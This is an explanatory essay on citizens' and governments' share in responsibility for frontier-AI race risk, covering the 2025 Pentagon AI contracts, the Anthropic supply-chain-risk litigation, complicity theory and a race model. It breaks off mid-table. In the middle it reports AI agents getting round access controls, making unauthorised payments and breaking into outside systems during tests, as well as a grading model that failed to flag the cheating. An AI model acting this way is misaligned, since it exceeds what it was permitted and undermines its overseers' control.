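# Government contracts with frontier AI labs and citizens' share in responsibility for the AI race

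## What governments buy from frontier AI labs, and what it means to share responsibility

Governments have become customers of frontier AI labs, the companies that train general-purpose models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Public bodies buy access to these models for office work, programming, analysis and military planning. In the United States, they buy it through defence contracts dating from 2025 and government-wide deals priced at about a dollar per agency.

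Some labs that sell to governments think their own technology might contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic was among the labs that signed with the Pentagon in 2025. In October of that year, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". An American taxpayer did not choose the supplier, cannot cancel the contract and paid a tiny part of the price. Still, public money went to a company that admits to some chance of disaster, and the disaster would also fall on people in countries that had no say. Does responsibility for that chance pass to the state that paid, to the officials who signed, or to the taxpayer?

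### Race risk and the evidence for it

This section concerns race risk, the chance of catastrophe that labs create by developing frontier AI in competition with one another, with states competing behind them. A lab that spends three more months on safety tests may fall three months behind a rival, so each lab has a reason to spend less time on them than it would without rivals. Race risk is separate from the harm caused by using a purchased system. If a welfare office's chatbot gives a claimant wrong advice, or a targeting system picks the wrong building, the buyer is responsible for how it used the product. Race risk comes from the way labs develop their models, so it would exist even if agencies never used the software they bought.

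There are signs that competition affects the labs in this way. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin complained, among other things, that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk, and that it had said publicly that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei defended dropping the commitments as necessary flexibility and conceded that the company could have handled the comment better. The comment is a fair statement of the reasoning that drives a race.

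The most careful public assessments of the risk concern misalignment, which means that a model fails to follow instructions or does things its developer did not authorize and would not have wanted. In its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to mid-July, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low, while noting that the evidence could still support the older rating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed that part of the report in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".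 Because their judgment depends mainly on the models' limited capabilities, it stops applying as the labs compete to make models more capable.

The October review was light, with three authors working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing and METR changed no conclusion. A second assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

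OpenAI's published cases of misbehaving agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) are more concrete. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted nineteen by mid-October. Most were from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website after getting round controls that had at first blocked it. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that no tester had given it. Both models wrote doubts about permission or ethics in their reasoning before they went ahead. In the hospital case, a second model that OpenAI used to grade the first one's work did not consistently flag the behaviour, which matters because a model whose cheating earns a good grade becomes more likely to cheat again.

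This applies to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of them. None of the incidents came near a catastrophe, but they are indirectly relevant to the risks of the AI race because they show that today's models sometimes act outside their instructions and that their makers sometimes find out late.

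Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two labs. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the strongest unreleased models can be safely released, and those models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. These anonymous accounts cannot establish how common the concerns are, because worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But the sources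 know the unreleased models, and METR's verdicts on the July models do not settle the concerns about them.

One can accept these facts and still deny that the labs do wrong. One view is that the risk is overstated. METR twice agreed that the risk was low, and in Anthropic's four break-ins the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, when a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of that misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, but Mowshowitz records that it later walked the letter back. Another view is that the risk is real and worth taking. Amodei defends a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier raises standards for the whole industry and has much more influence than it would from behind.

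Neither view is foolish, but a low probability of disaster does not by itself make the risk acceptable when the possible loss is so large. As a hypothetical example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, and a company would need a very good argument for running that risk to make better software. If imposing this risk is wrong, it is wrong even if no disaster follows, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people on the road.

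### Two accounts of complicity

The dispute over whether the labs do wrong matters to the taxpayer because complicity is responsibility for a wrong that somebody else commits. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, explains that in Anglo-American criminal law the accomplice's liability is derivative, meaning that it depends on the liability of the principal, the person who commits the crime. Here, the labs' wrong would be imposing race risk without justification. If the labs are justified in running the risk, a government that pays them is not complicit, though the contract may be wrong for other reasons.

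If the labs do act wrongly, what would make a customer complicit? In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz tries to explain how people can be accountable for what they do together when no one person's part seems to matter. He mentions a firing squad, where each member can ease his conscience by thinking that his own rifle may hold the blank cartridge. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about a talk by Kutz, the problem comes from two common-sense assumptions: that I am accountable for a harm only if my act made a difference to it, and only if I could have controlled whether it happened. Together, these assumptions excuse nearly everyone who takes part in a large enough wrong. Kutz's main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many airmen took part that hardly any could have changed the outcome by staying at home.

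Kutz rejects both assumptions and bases accountability on intention instead. People act with a participatory intention when they mean to do their part in something a group does together. Anyone who takes part in a collective wrong with this intention is accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference their own part makes. The airman who drops bombs as his part in the raid is accountable for the whole raid.

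In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin require less for an act to count as complicity, then grade how bad it is. In the basic case, someone is complicit if they contribute to a wrong and know, or should know, that they are doing so. How bad their complicity is depends on how bad the wrong is, how much they knew, how freely they acted, how large and central their contribution was, and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. *What is complicity?*, a set of notes on Lepora and Goodin's categories, gives the example of a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. The teller is complicit in the robbery but excusable, because the robber left them no real choice.

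*Against Accomplice Liability* (Kaiserman 2021) describes a case that the two accounts treat differently. A gun trader knows that a customer wants a gun in order to kill a particular man. She doesn't want the man to die, but she sells the gun anyway, and the customer kills him. On Kutz's principle it is hard to count her as complicit, because she intended to make a sale, not to take part in a killing, and so lacks the participatory intention. (Kutz treats people who merely facilitate a wrong as a separate and more difficult problem.) On Lepora and Goodin's account she is gravely complicit, because the wrong is murder, she knew about it, nobody forced her, and she supplied the weapon. She is still less bad than a partner in the plot, because she doesn't share the killer's purpose. If the customer could have bought the same gun next door, her contribution would be less central and her complicity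 somewhat lighter. If he had threatened her child, she would be in the teller's position.

Kutz's verdict on the trader seems too lenient. In *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, Lawson (2013) proposes widening the principle from intentional to knowing participation. Criminal lawyers disagree on a similar point. Bazargan-Forward reports that the American judge Learned Hand required an accomplice to act with the purpose of helping the crime succeed, while others hold that knowledge is enough.

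A ministry that buys a chatbot to summarize letters has no more interest in an AI race than the trader has in the killing. It is probably not complicit in race risk under Kutz's unamended principle, but it may be under Lepora and Goodin's account, to a degree that depends on how much the money helps. The case for complicity is stronger when a government buys from its national labs to help them beat foreign ones, because it has made winning the race its own aim. Under a test of what the buyer knew or should have known, the labs' risk reports and incident pages are evidence that there may be a wrong, and they also make it difficult for an official to plead ignorance of it.

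Some philosophers doubt that anyone can be complicit in a wrong without contributing to it causally. Gardner's *Complicity and causality* (2007) argues that the only way to participate in another's wrong is to contribute causally to it. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (*Philosophia*, 2013) adds that when we hold people to account for an event, we assume that their actions and intentions help explain why it happened, and that without this assumption it is hard to see the purpose of holding them to account.

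Bazargan-Forward's Assassination Fund case raises a difficulty for this position. A villain openly collects money to hire a hitman, and hundreds of criminals send small sums that total far more than the job costs. No single donation was needed, and one of them may even go unspent, yet every donor seems liable for the murder. One taxpayer's share of a federal contract is similarly small, so its size alone does not excuse the taxpayer. But the donors gave freely and wanted the man dead. Their guilt rests on an intention that most taxpayers lack, so the case does not show that most taxpayers share that guilt.

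### Blame, costs and the duty to help

"Responsible" can mean several things, and much confusion about the taxpayer comes from conflating them. To blame someone is to judge that they acted badly and deserve criticism for it. Liability to bear costs means that someone can fairly be made to pay, even if they are not at fault. The law recognizes this in vicarious liability. Bazargan-Forward notes that a defendant who did nothing wrong can be liable for another person's conduct because of a formal relationship between them, such as that of parent and child. Remedial responsibility is a duty to help stop or repair a harm. It can fall on people who neither caused the harm nor profited from it, perhaps because they are well placed to act.

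In the gun shop example, different kinds of responsibility fall on different people. The trader who made the sale deserves blame. If she was an employee, the shop's owner may have to compensate the dead man's family, even though the owner was abroad that week and had forbidden such sales. A neighbour who overheard the threat and had a telephone ought to have called the police, despite having no part in the sale and owing no compensation.

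A taxpayer who voted against the government and wrote to a representative about the contract may deserve no blame. The same person might still have to bear part of the cost if the state ever owed compensation, since states pay with taxes, and might still have a duty to press for better terms. Whether citizens are to blame is therefore a separate question from whether they must share the cost or help reduce the risk.

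To blame taxpayers for a government's contract with an AI lab, an accuser has to establish several things in order. The government must have bought something from the lab on identifiable terms, and the purchase must have contributed to the race, whether through money or through the standing that a government customer confers. The purchase must also lack a sufficient justification, such as military necessity. The officials who chose the supplier must be answerable for the choice, and some relation, such as democratic authorization, must make that choice attributable to the citizens in whose name they made it. Only then does it make sense to ask what remedy a citizen owes for complicity. By contrast, a duty to help that rests on a citizen's ability to help requires only a serious risk and some real power to reduce it.

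## The Pentagon contracts of 2025 and the dispute over their terms

The best-documented government purchases of frontier AI are four agreements the Pentagon made in the summer of 2025. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed with OpenAI in June and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each agreement had a two-year term and a ceiling of $200 million. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* reported that the total would reach $800 million only if the office exercised every option in all four.

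A contract's ceiling limits what the government may spend but does not oblige it to spend that much. The Pentagon commits money as it orders work, and an option is further work that it may order later or not at all. The four labs agreed to build prototypes, which the Pentagon usually buys through an "other transaction agreement", a type of contract exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. The Pentagon pays for agreed development and testing without having to buy a finished system, though a successful prototype can lead to a larger production contract without a new competition.

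Breaking Defense gave only the contracts' ceilings, not the amounts the Pentagon has actually paid, and so did The Intercept's much fuller account, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Every lab may have received much less than the $200 million in the headlines. A taxpayer's share calculated from the ceilings is therefore an upper limit.

### What the released documents show

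The Intercept, a news site, sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. All four labs agreed to build tools that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned applications included "warfighting", automated decisions, logistics and intelligence. The prototypes became the basis of the AI tools that the Pentagon now uses on its classified networks.

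The Pentagon was buying expertise along with software. Under a provision common to all four agreements, the labs brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting it. In return they may receive test data and briefings on military missions and threats, partly "to inform development / release of technologies". Engineers and policy experts from all four labs join the military in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as games. One aim stated in the contracts is "iterative refinement of frontier AI models to address real-world challenges", in fields that include cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Under an amendment dated 27 February 2026, OpenAI will also place engineers inside the military, where they may work at combatant commands and in other "warfighting support settings".

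Under these terms, the Pentagon does more than buy a finished product, since what it tells the labs may influence what they build next. But the terms are weak evidence about the AI race, because they show only that both sides meant to adapt models to military work, not that any lab trained a model sooner or tested it less because of the contract.

The labs must also carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" for the Pentagon, in which they predict the dangers their coming models might pose. The stated purpose is to keep new models from surprising the department and to help it reduce their dangers. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI and is now chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that labs have a conflict of interest when they judge their own products. In her view, their forecasts so far have had little evidence behind them and have favoured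 speculative dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She would prefer independent assessment.

Khlaaf may be right about the quality of the forecasts, but the clause is also evidence of what officials knew, which Lepora and Goodin use as one measure of how bad complicity is. The Pentagon asked in writing for warnings about the technology it was buying, so its officials could hardly say later that they had never thought of the danger. Yet none of the terms The Intercept quotes makes payment depend on what a lab does about the risks it forecasts. The redacted passages could contain such a term, though nobody involved has claimed this.

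### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

Labs train their models to refuse some requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declines to help rank targets for drone strikes. A military has reason to want fewer refusals than the public gets, and the dispute is over how far OpenAI agreed to reduce them.

One of the released documents, a contract version labelled P00003, required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the text defined these as models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both parties signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version P00003. OpenAI denies that it accepted the quoted phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the released text appeared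 to be an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

The Intercept asked only for executed contracts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Later the same day, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that answer. Some days after that, the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI.

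OpenAI's denial is specific, and including a stray draft in a records release is an ordinary mistake. The signed text would settle the matter, but the government blacked out the corresponding passage of the 27 February agreement. The Intercept sued OpenAI over copyright in 2024, although that does not change what the documents contain. By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon proposed the language, so the dispute is mainly about whether OpenAI agreed to it.

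### Any lawful use

The conflict with Anthropic was much more public. American intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of what followed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The Pentagon knew this when its security agency cleared the company for top-secret work after eighteen months of vetting. The limits were purely contractual, because once Claude was running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic could not see what officials asked of it, change it or shut it down.

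The dispute began in autumn 2025, in talks about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal for commercial AI. The portal opened that December to more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors, at first offering only Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Claude was supposed to be included too, but the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with an any-lawful-use term, which lets the government use a system for any legal purpose, whatever the vendor's policy says. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include the any-lawful-use term in all its contracts for AI services.

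Amodei defended the two limits in a long exchange of emails with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would do, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he offered more than once to help it move to another supplier.

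The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a red line. Thayer (2026) later argued for the America First Policy Institute, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

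That is a good argument against a company that wants to be consulted in the middle of a battle. It is weaker against a limit stated in advance, because a buyer who dislikes the limit can go elsewhere. On surveillance, the two sides did disagree about who should decide what is allowed when the law has fallen behind the technology. The Pentagon could argue that Congress and the courts should fill such gaps, and that nobody elected Anthropic. Anthropic could reply that a company still has to decide what it will sell until Congress and the courts act.

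On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on the 26th, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

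OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks the same day, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". Google and xAI soon reached their own agreements. OpenAI says its contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. On paper, that is more than Anthropic had asked for. The Intercept concluded that the contract's wording still allows any use the government considers legal.

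### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the challenges went to two courts. The older law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation under that law on 27 August 2026.

Lin found the government's case slim. All of its reasoning was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. In court the Pentagon backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its lawyers also pointed to an episode in 2025 when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency had been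 using the ordinary commercial version, and nothing suggested malice. The most awkward evidence for the government was an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying "we are very close here" on a new contract.

Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic and lacked "any articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". She ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech, that they gave Anthropic no chance to respond before they took effect, and that they went beyond what section 3252 allows. She rejected a further claim about the separation of powers. She also said that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes, so the ruling gave Anthropic no right to a contract.

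The second designation used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of military technology in wartime. On 25 September a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one.

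Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the fullest account of the opinion. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic answered that it has no kill switch. The majority found this insufficient because the company shapes each new version of Claude in training and the Pentagon cannot stay with an old version indefinitely. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

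The majority also relied on an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael said this made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Lin had noted that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to the use. On free speech, the majority agreed that the law protects Anthropic's advocacy for AI safety, but found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

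Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she took the word to mean something similarly subversive and deceptive. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she said the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Bot Mutiny reports that she also warned that the next supplier would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) similarly criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

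The rulings are compatible as readings of two different statutes. A company that openly limits the use of its product is hardly an adversary under the older law, but it may still "manipulate" the product under the majority's reading of the newer one. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252. The rulings' findings on motive are harder to reconcile, since Lin saw punishment for criticism where Katsas saw a response to a failed negotiation. This may be partly because Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which look much more like punishment than a decision not to buy does.

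Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Anthropic's model was unpredictable, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The same is true of the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which the Pentagon went on buying, so these concerns can't justify designating Anthropic alone. Anthropic differed in insisting on restrictions, and the case for the designation depends on whether that insistence justifies it.

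On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November, the request was still pending and the two sides had not settled. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

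Meanwhile the Pentagon was removing Claude, which took months. The Intercept cites a March *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That included all work on Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence system, built by Palantir. He expected to finish the move by the end of the month.

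### A quarrel about uses

This dispute is almost entirely about how the Pentagon may use a model after a lab has built it. Both of Anthropic's red lines limit use, and refusal rates determine which uses a model will assist. Another question of use is whether Claude played any part in the American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war. Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know.

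The dispute has little bearing on the risk from the AI race, which comes from developing the models. If the Pentagon had accepted both red lines in February, or if Anthropic had given in and signed, Anthropic would still have gone on training its next model against the same rivals and under the same pressure to finish first. In the negotiations that Lin describes, neither side asked for a slower pace, an outside audit of the lab or a limit on what it might train. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, but they test whether the finished model suits the Pentagon's work. A model that passes may still have come from a lab that took dangerous shortcuts or is running something more dangerous internally.

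The dispute has some bearing on how labs develop AI. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was partly about how reliable current models are, which depends on how labs train and test them. Henderson's warning also applies more widely than she suggested. If the government can blacklist a supplier for insisting on a safety restriction, other labs have a reason not to insist on any, and that could include restrictions on development. This fear is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far.

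A person can therefore take either side in the dispute without having settled whether the purchases contribute to race risk. Someone who agrees with Hegseth about military authority may still object to paying labs that race. Admirers of Anthropic's refusal still have to ask what the Pentagon's money did for the company before February 2026. Michael's reason for wanting several suppliers is more relevant to race risk than either red line. He told Vincent that depending on one model had been a mistake, whichever company made the model, because the industry leader changes every month, perhaps every week, and a model that "hadn't kept up with the frontier" would leave soldiers worse off. A lab that paused for three months of safety tests would have reason to expect a customer with this view to move its work to a rival.

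## How public purchasing sustains the labs and the race

A government contract can strengthen a lab's position in the AI race in four ways. It brings in revenue. It gives investors a reason to expect more public business, which makes it easier for the lab to raise capital. Joint engineering and access to classified work may teach the lab things it could not learn elsewhere. The contract also puts pressure on rival labs and states to keep up. The revenue is the easiest effect to measure, and it is very small. The other effects might be larger, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

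### Direct revenue

The Pentagon's four agreements of 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million over two years, come to at most $400 million a year, or $100 million for each lab. Anthropic's accounts are the best known because it has to publish a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October, and the company added third-quarter figures a week later. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts its revenue for the quarter at $17 billion. The ceiling on its Pentagon agreement works out to $25 million a quarter, about 0.15 per cent of that revenue.

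The contract was a larger share of Anthropic's revenue when the company signed it. Fortune (2026), citing documents for prospective investors, reported revenue of $787 million for the second quarter of 2025, so $25 million would have been about 3 per cent of it.

Anthropic has public customers besides the Pentagon. In March 2026, when the company was asking a court to lift its blacklisting, its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, described what it stood to lose. According to domain-b's *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse*, Anthropic had expected public-sector revenue to approach $500 million in 2026. That is about 1.5 per cent of the $33.3 billion the company took in during the first nine months of the year. Anthropic wanted to show the court how much the government was hurting it, so it had no reason to understate the figure.

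The contracts are smaller still compared with industry investment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The Pentagon's maximum of $400 million a year is about a thousandth of that. Some of the $410 billion wasn't spent on AI, but even if only a tenth was, the Pentagon's maximum would equal about 1 per cent of the companies' AI investment.

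So the Pentagon's payments cannot be what keeps the labs in business. The comparison leaves out other public customers, such as intelligence agencies and foreign governments, and private firms that buy a model because the Pentagon uses it. Those firms may matter more than the contracts. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales* reports that Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the department. The comparison may also overstate the Pentagon's share, because it uses contract ceilings rather than actual payments. Revenue is also not profit, since a lab has to pay to run the models its customers use.

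A little more revenue probably would not make a lab train its next model sooner, either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand. A company with that much cash does not need $100 million from the Pentagon. It has more trouble getting computing power than money. Nolan reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which the company blamed mainly on computing power bought at short notice and high prices. Government users take up some of that capacity, so heavy government use could leave slightly less for training. A smaller lab with less cash would gain more from the same contract.

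### Capital, engineering and rivals

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is several times what it holds, so it needs investors and lenders to believe in its future sales. A government customer could make them more confident, especially if the prototypes it buys lead to larger orders.

The best evidence for this channel comes from Anthropic's loss of the government as a customer. Its executives told the court that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence and would make raising money more expensive. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo buying its products. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes a further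 warning that the company "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions".

Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are not forecasts. If the blacklisting worried investors, it did not leave Anthropic short of capital. At the end of September, seven months after the blacklisting, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. According to Sacra, an investor research site, its last private funding round alone raised $65 billion, more than 300 times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. The blacklisting is also an imperfect test of what a contract is worth, because Hegseth both stopped buying from Anthropic and labelled it a security risk, a label that a lab that had never sold to the Pentagon would not carry.

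Joint engineering gives a lab knowledge, whose value is harder to measure. The labs might learn from military test data and briefings how to make agents more reliable in difficult conditions, and some of those lessons might carry over to the general models they sell. But the contract terms show only that this is possible. The lessons may be too specialized to help with a general model, or the labs may learn the same things sooner from their many commercial users. Anthropic's experience is weak evidence for the second possibility. It had a weak third quarter compared with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz attributes to the quality of its recent models, its rules on keeping customers' data and perhaps the season. He does not list the loss of classified work as a reason.

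The pressure on rival labs is easier to see. OpenAI, Google and xAI quickly signed new agreements after Trump banned Anthropic, which shows that they want the business, but not that any of them cut its testing to get it. Michael's insistence on frontier models gives suppliers a reason to hurry, but so do large private customers, and there are many more of those. OpenAI was on course to earn over half its revenue from businesses by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

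*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one state races to build artificial general intelligence, its rivals become more likely to race too. If so, a government that buys AI to get ahead may also provoke the competition it hopes to win. The danger of a catastrophe may not hold either side back, even though standard investment theory predicts that firms will wait when a mistake would be very damaging. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if the winner gains a large advantage and a disaster would hit every player, whoever caused it, then a player who waits gives up the chance at that advantage and is still exposed to a rival's mistake. In the paper's model, the players race as if the risk did not exist, however large the catastrophe.

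It is much less clear that Pentagon software contracts affect what the Chinese government does. China has its own military and commercial reasons to build advanced AI, and its leaders would probably react to strong American models even if no American agency bought them.

### A model of the race

A simple mathematical model shows how a large buyer could make a race safer or more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

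A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is high, teams differ so much in capability that skimping on safety gains them little.

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9, and *e* is 1. The leader would prefer to be totally safe, but its score would then be only 0.2, and the second team could win with any safety level below 0.7. To be sure of winning, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.9. The second team could match that only by taking no precautions, which would make a disaster certain, so it does not try. The leader wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's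 safety equals the gap between the two best teams' capabilities divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

The model doesn't include customers. But in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on it, a team's capability depends on its talent, money and other resources. A buyer can supply some of these. The table below starts from the same two teams and changes one thing at a time.

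| What the buyer does | Gap | *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Adds 0.1 to the leader's capability | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
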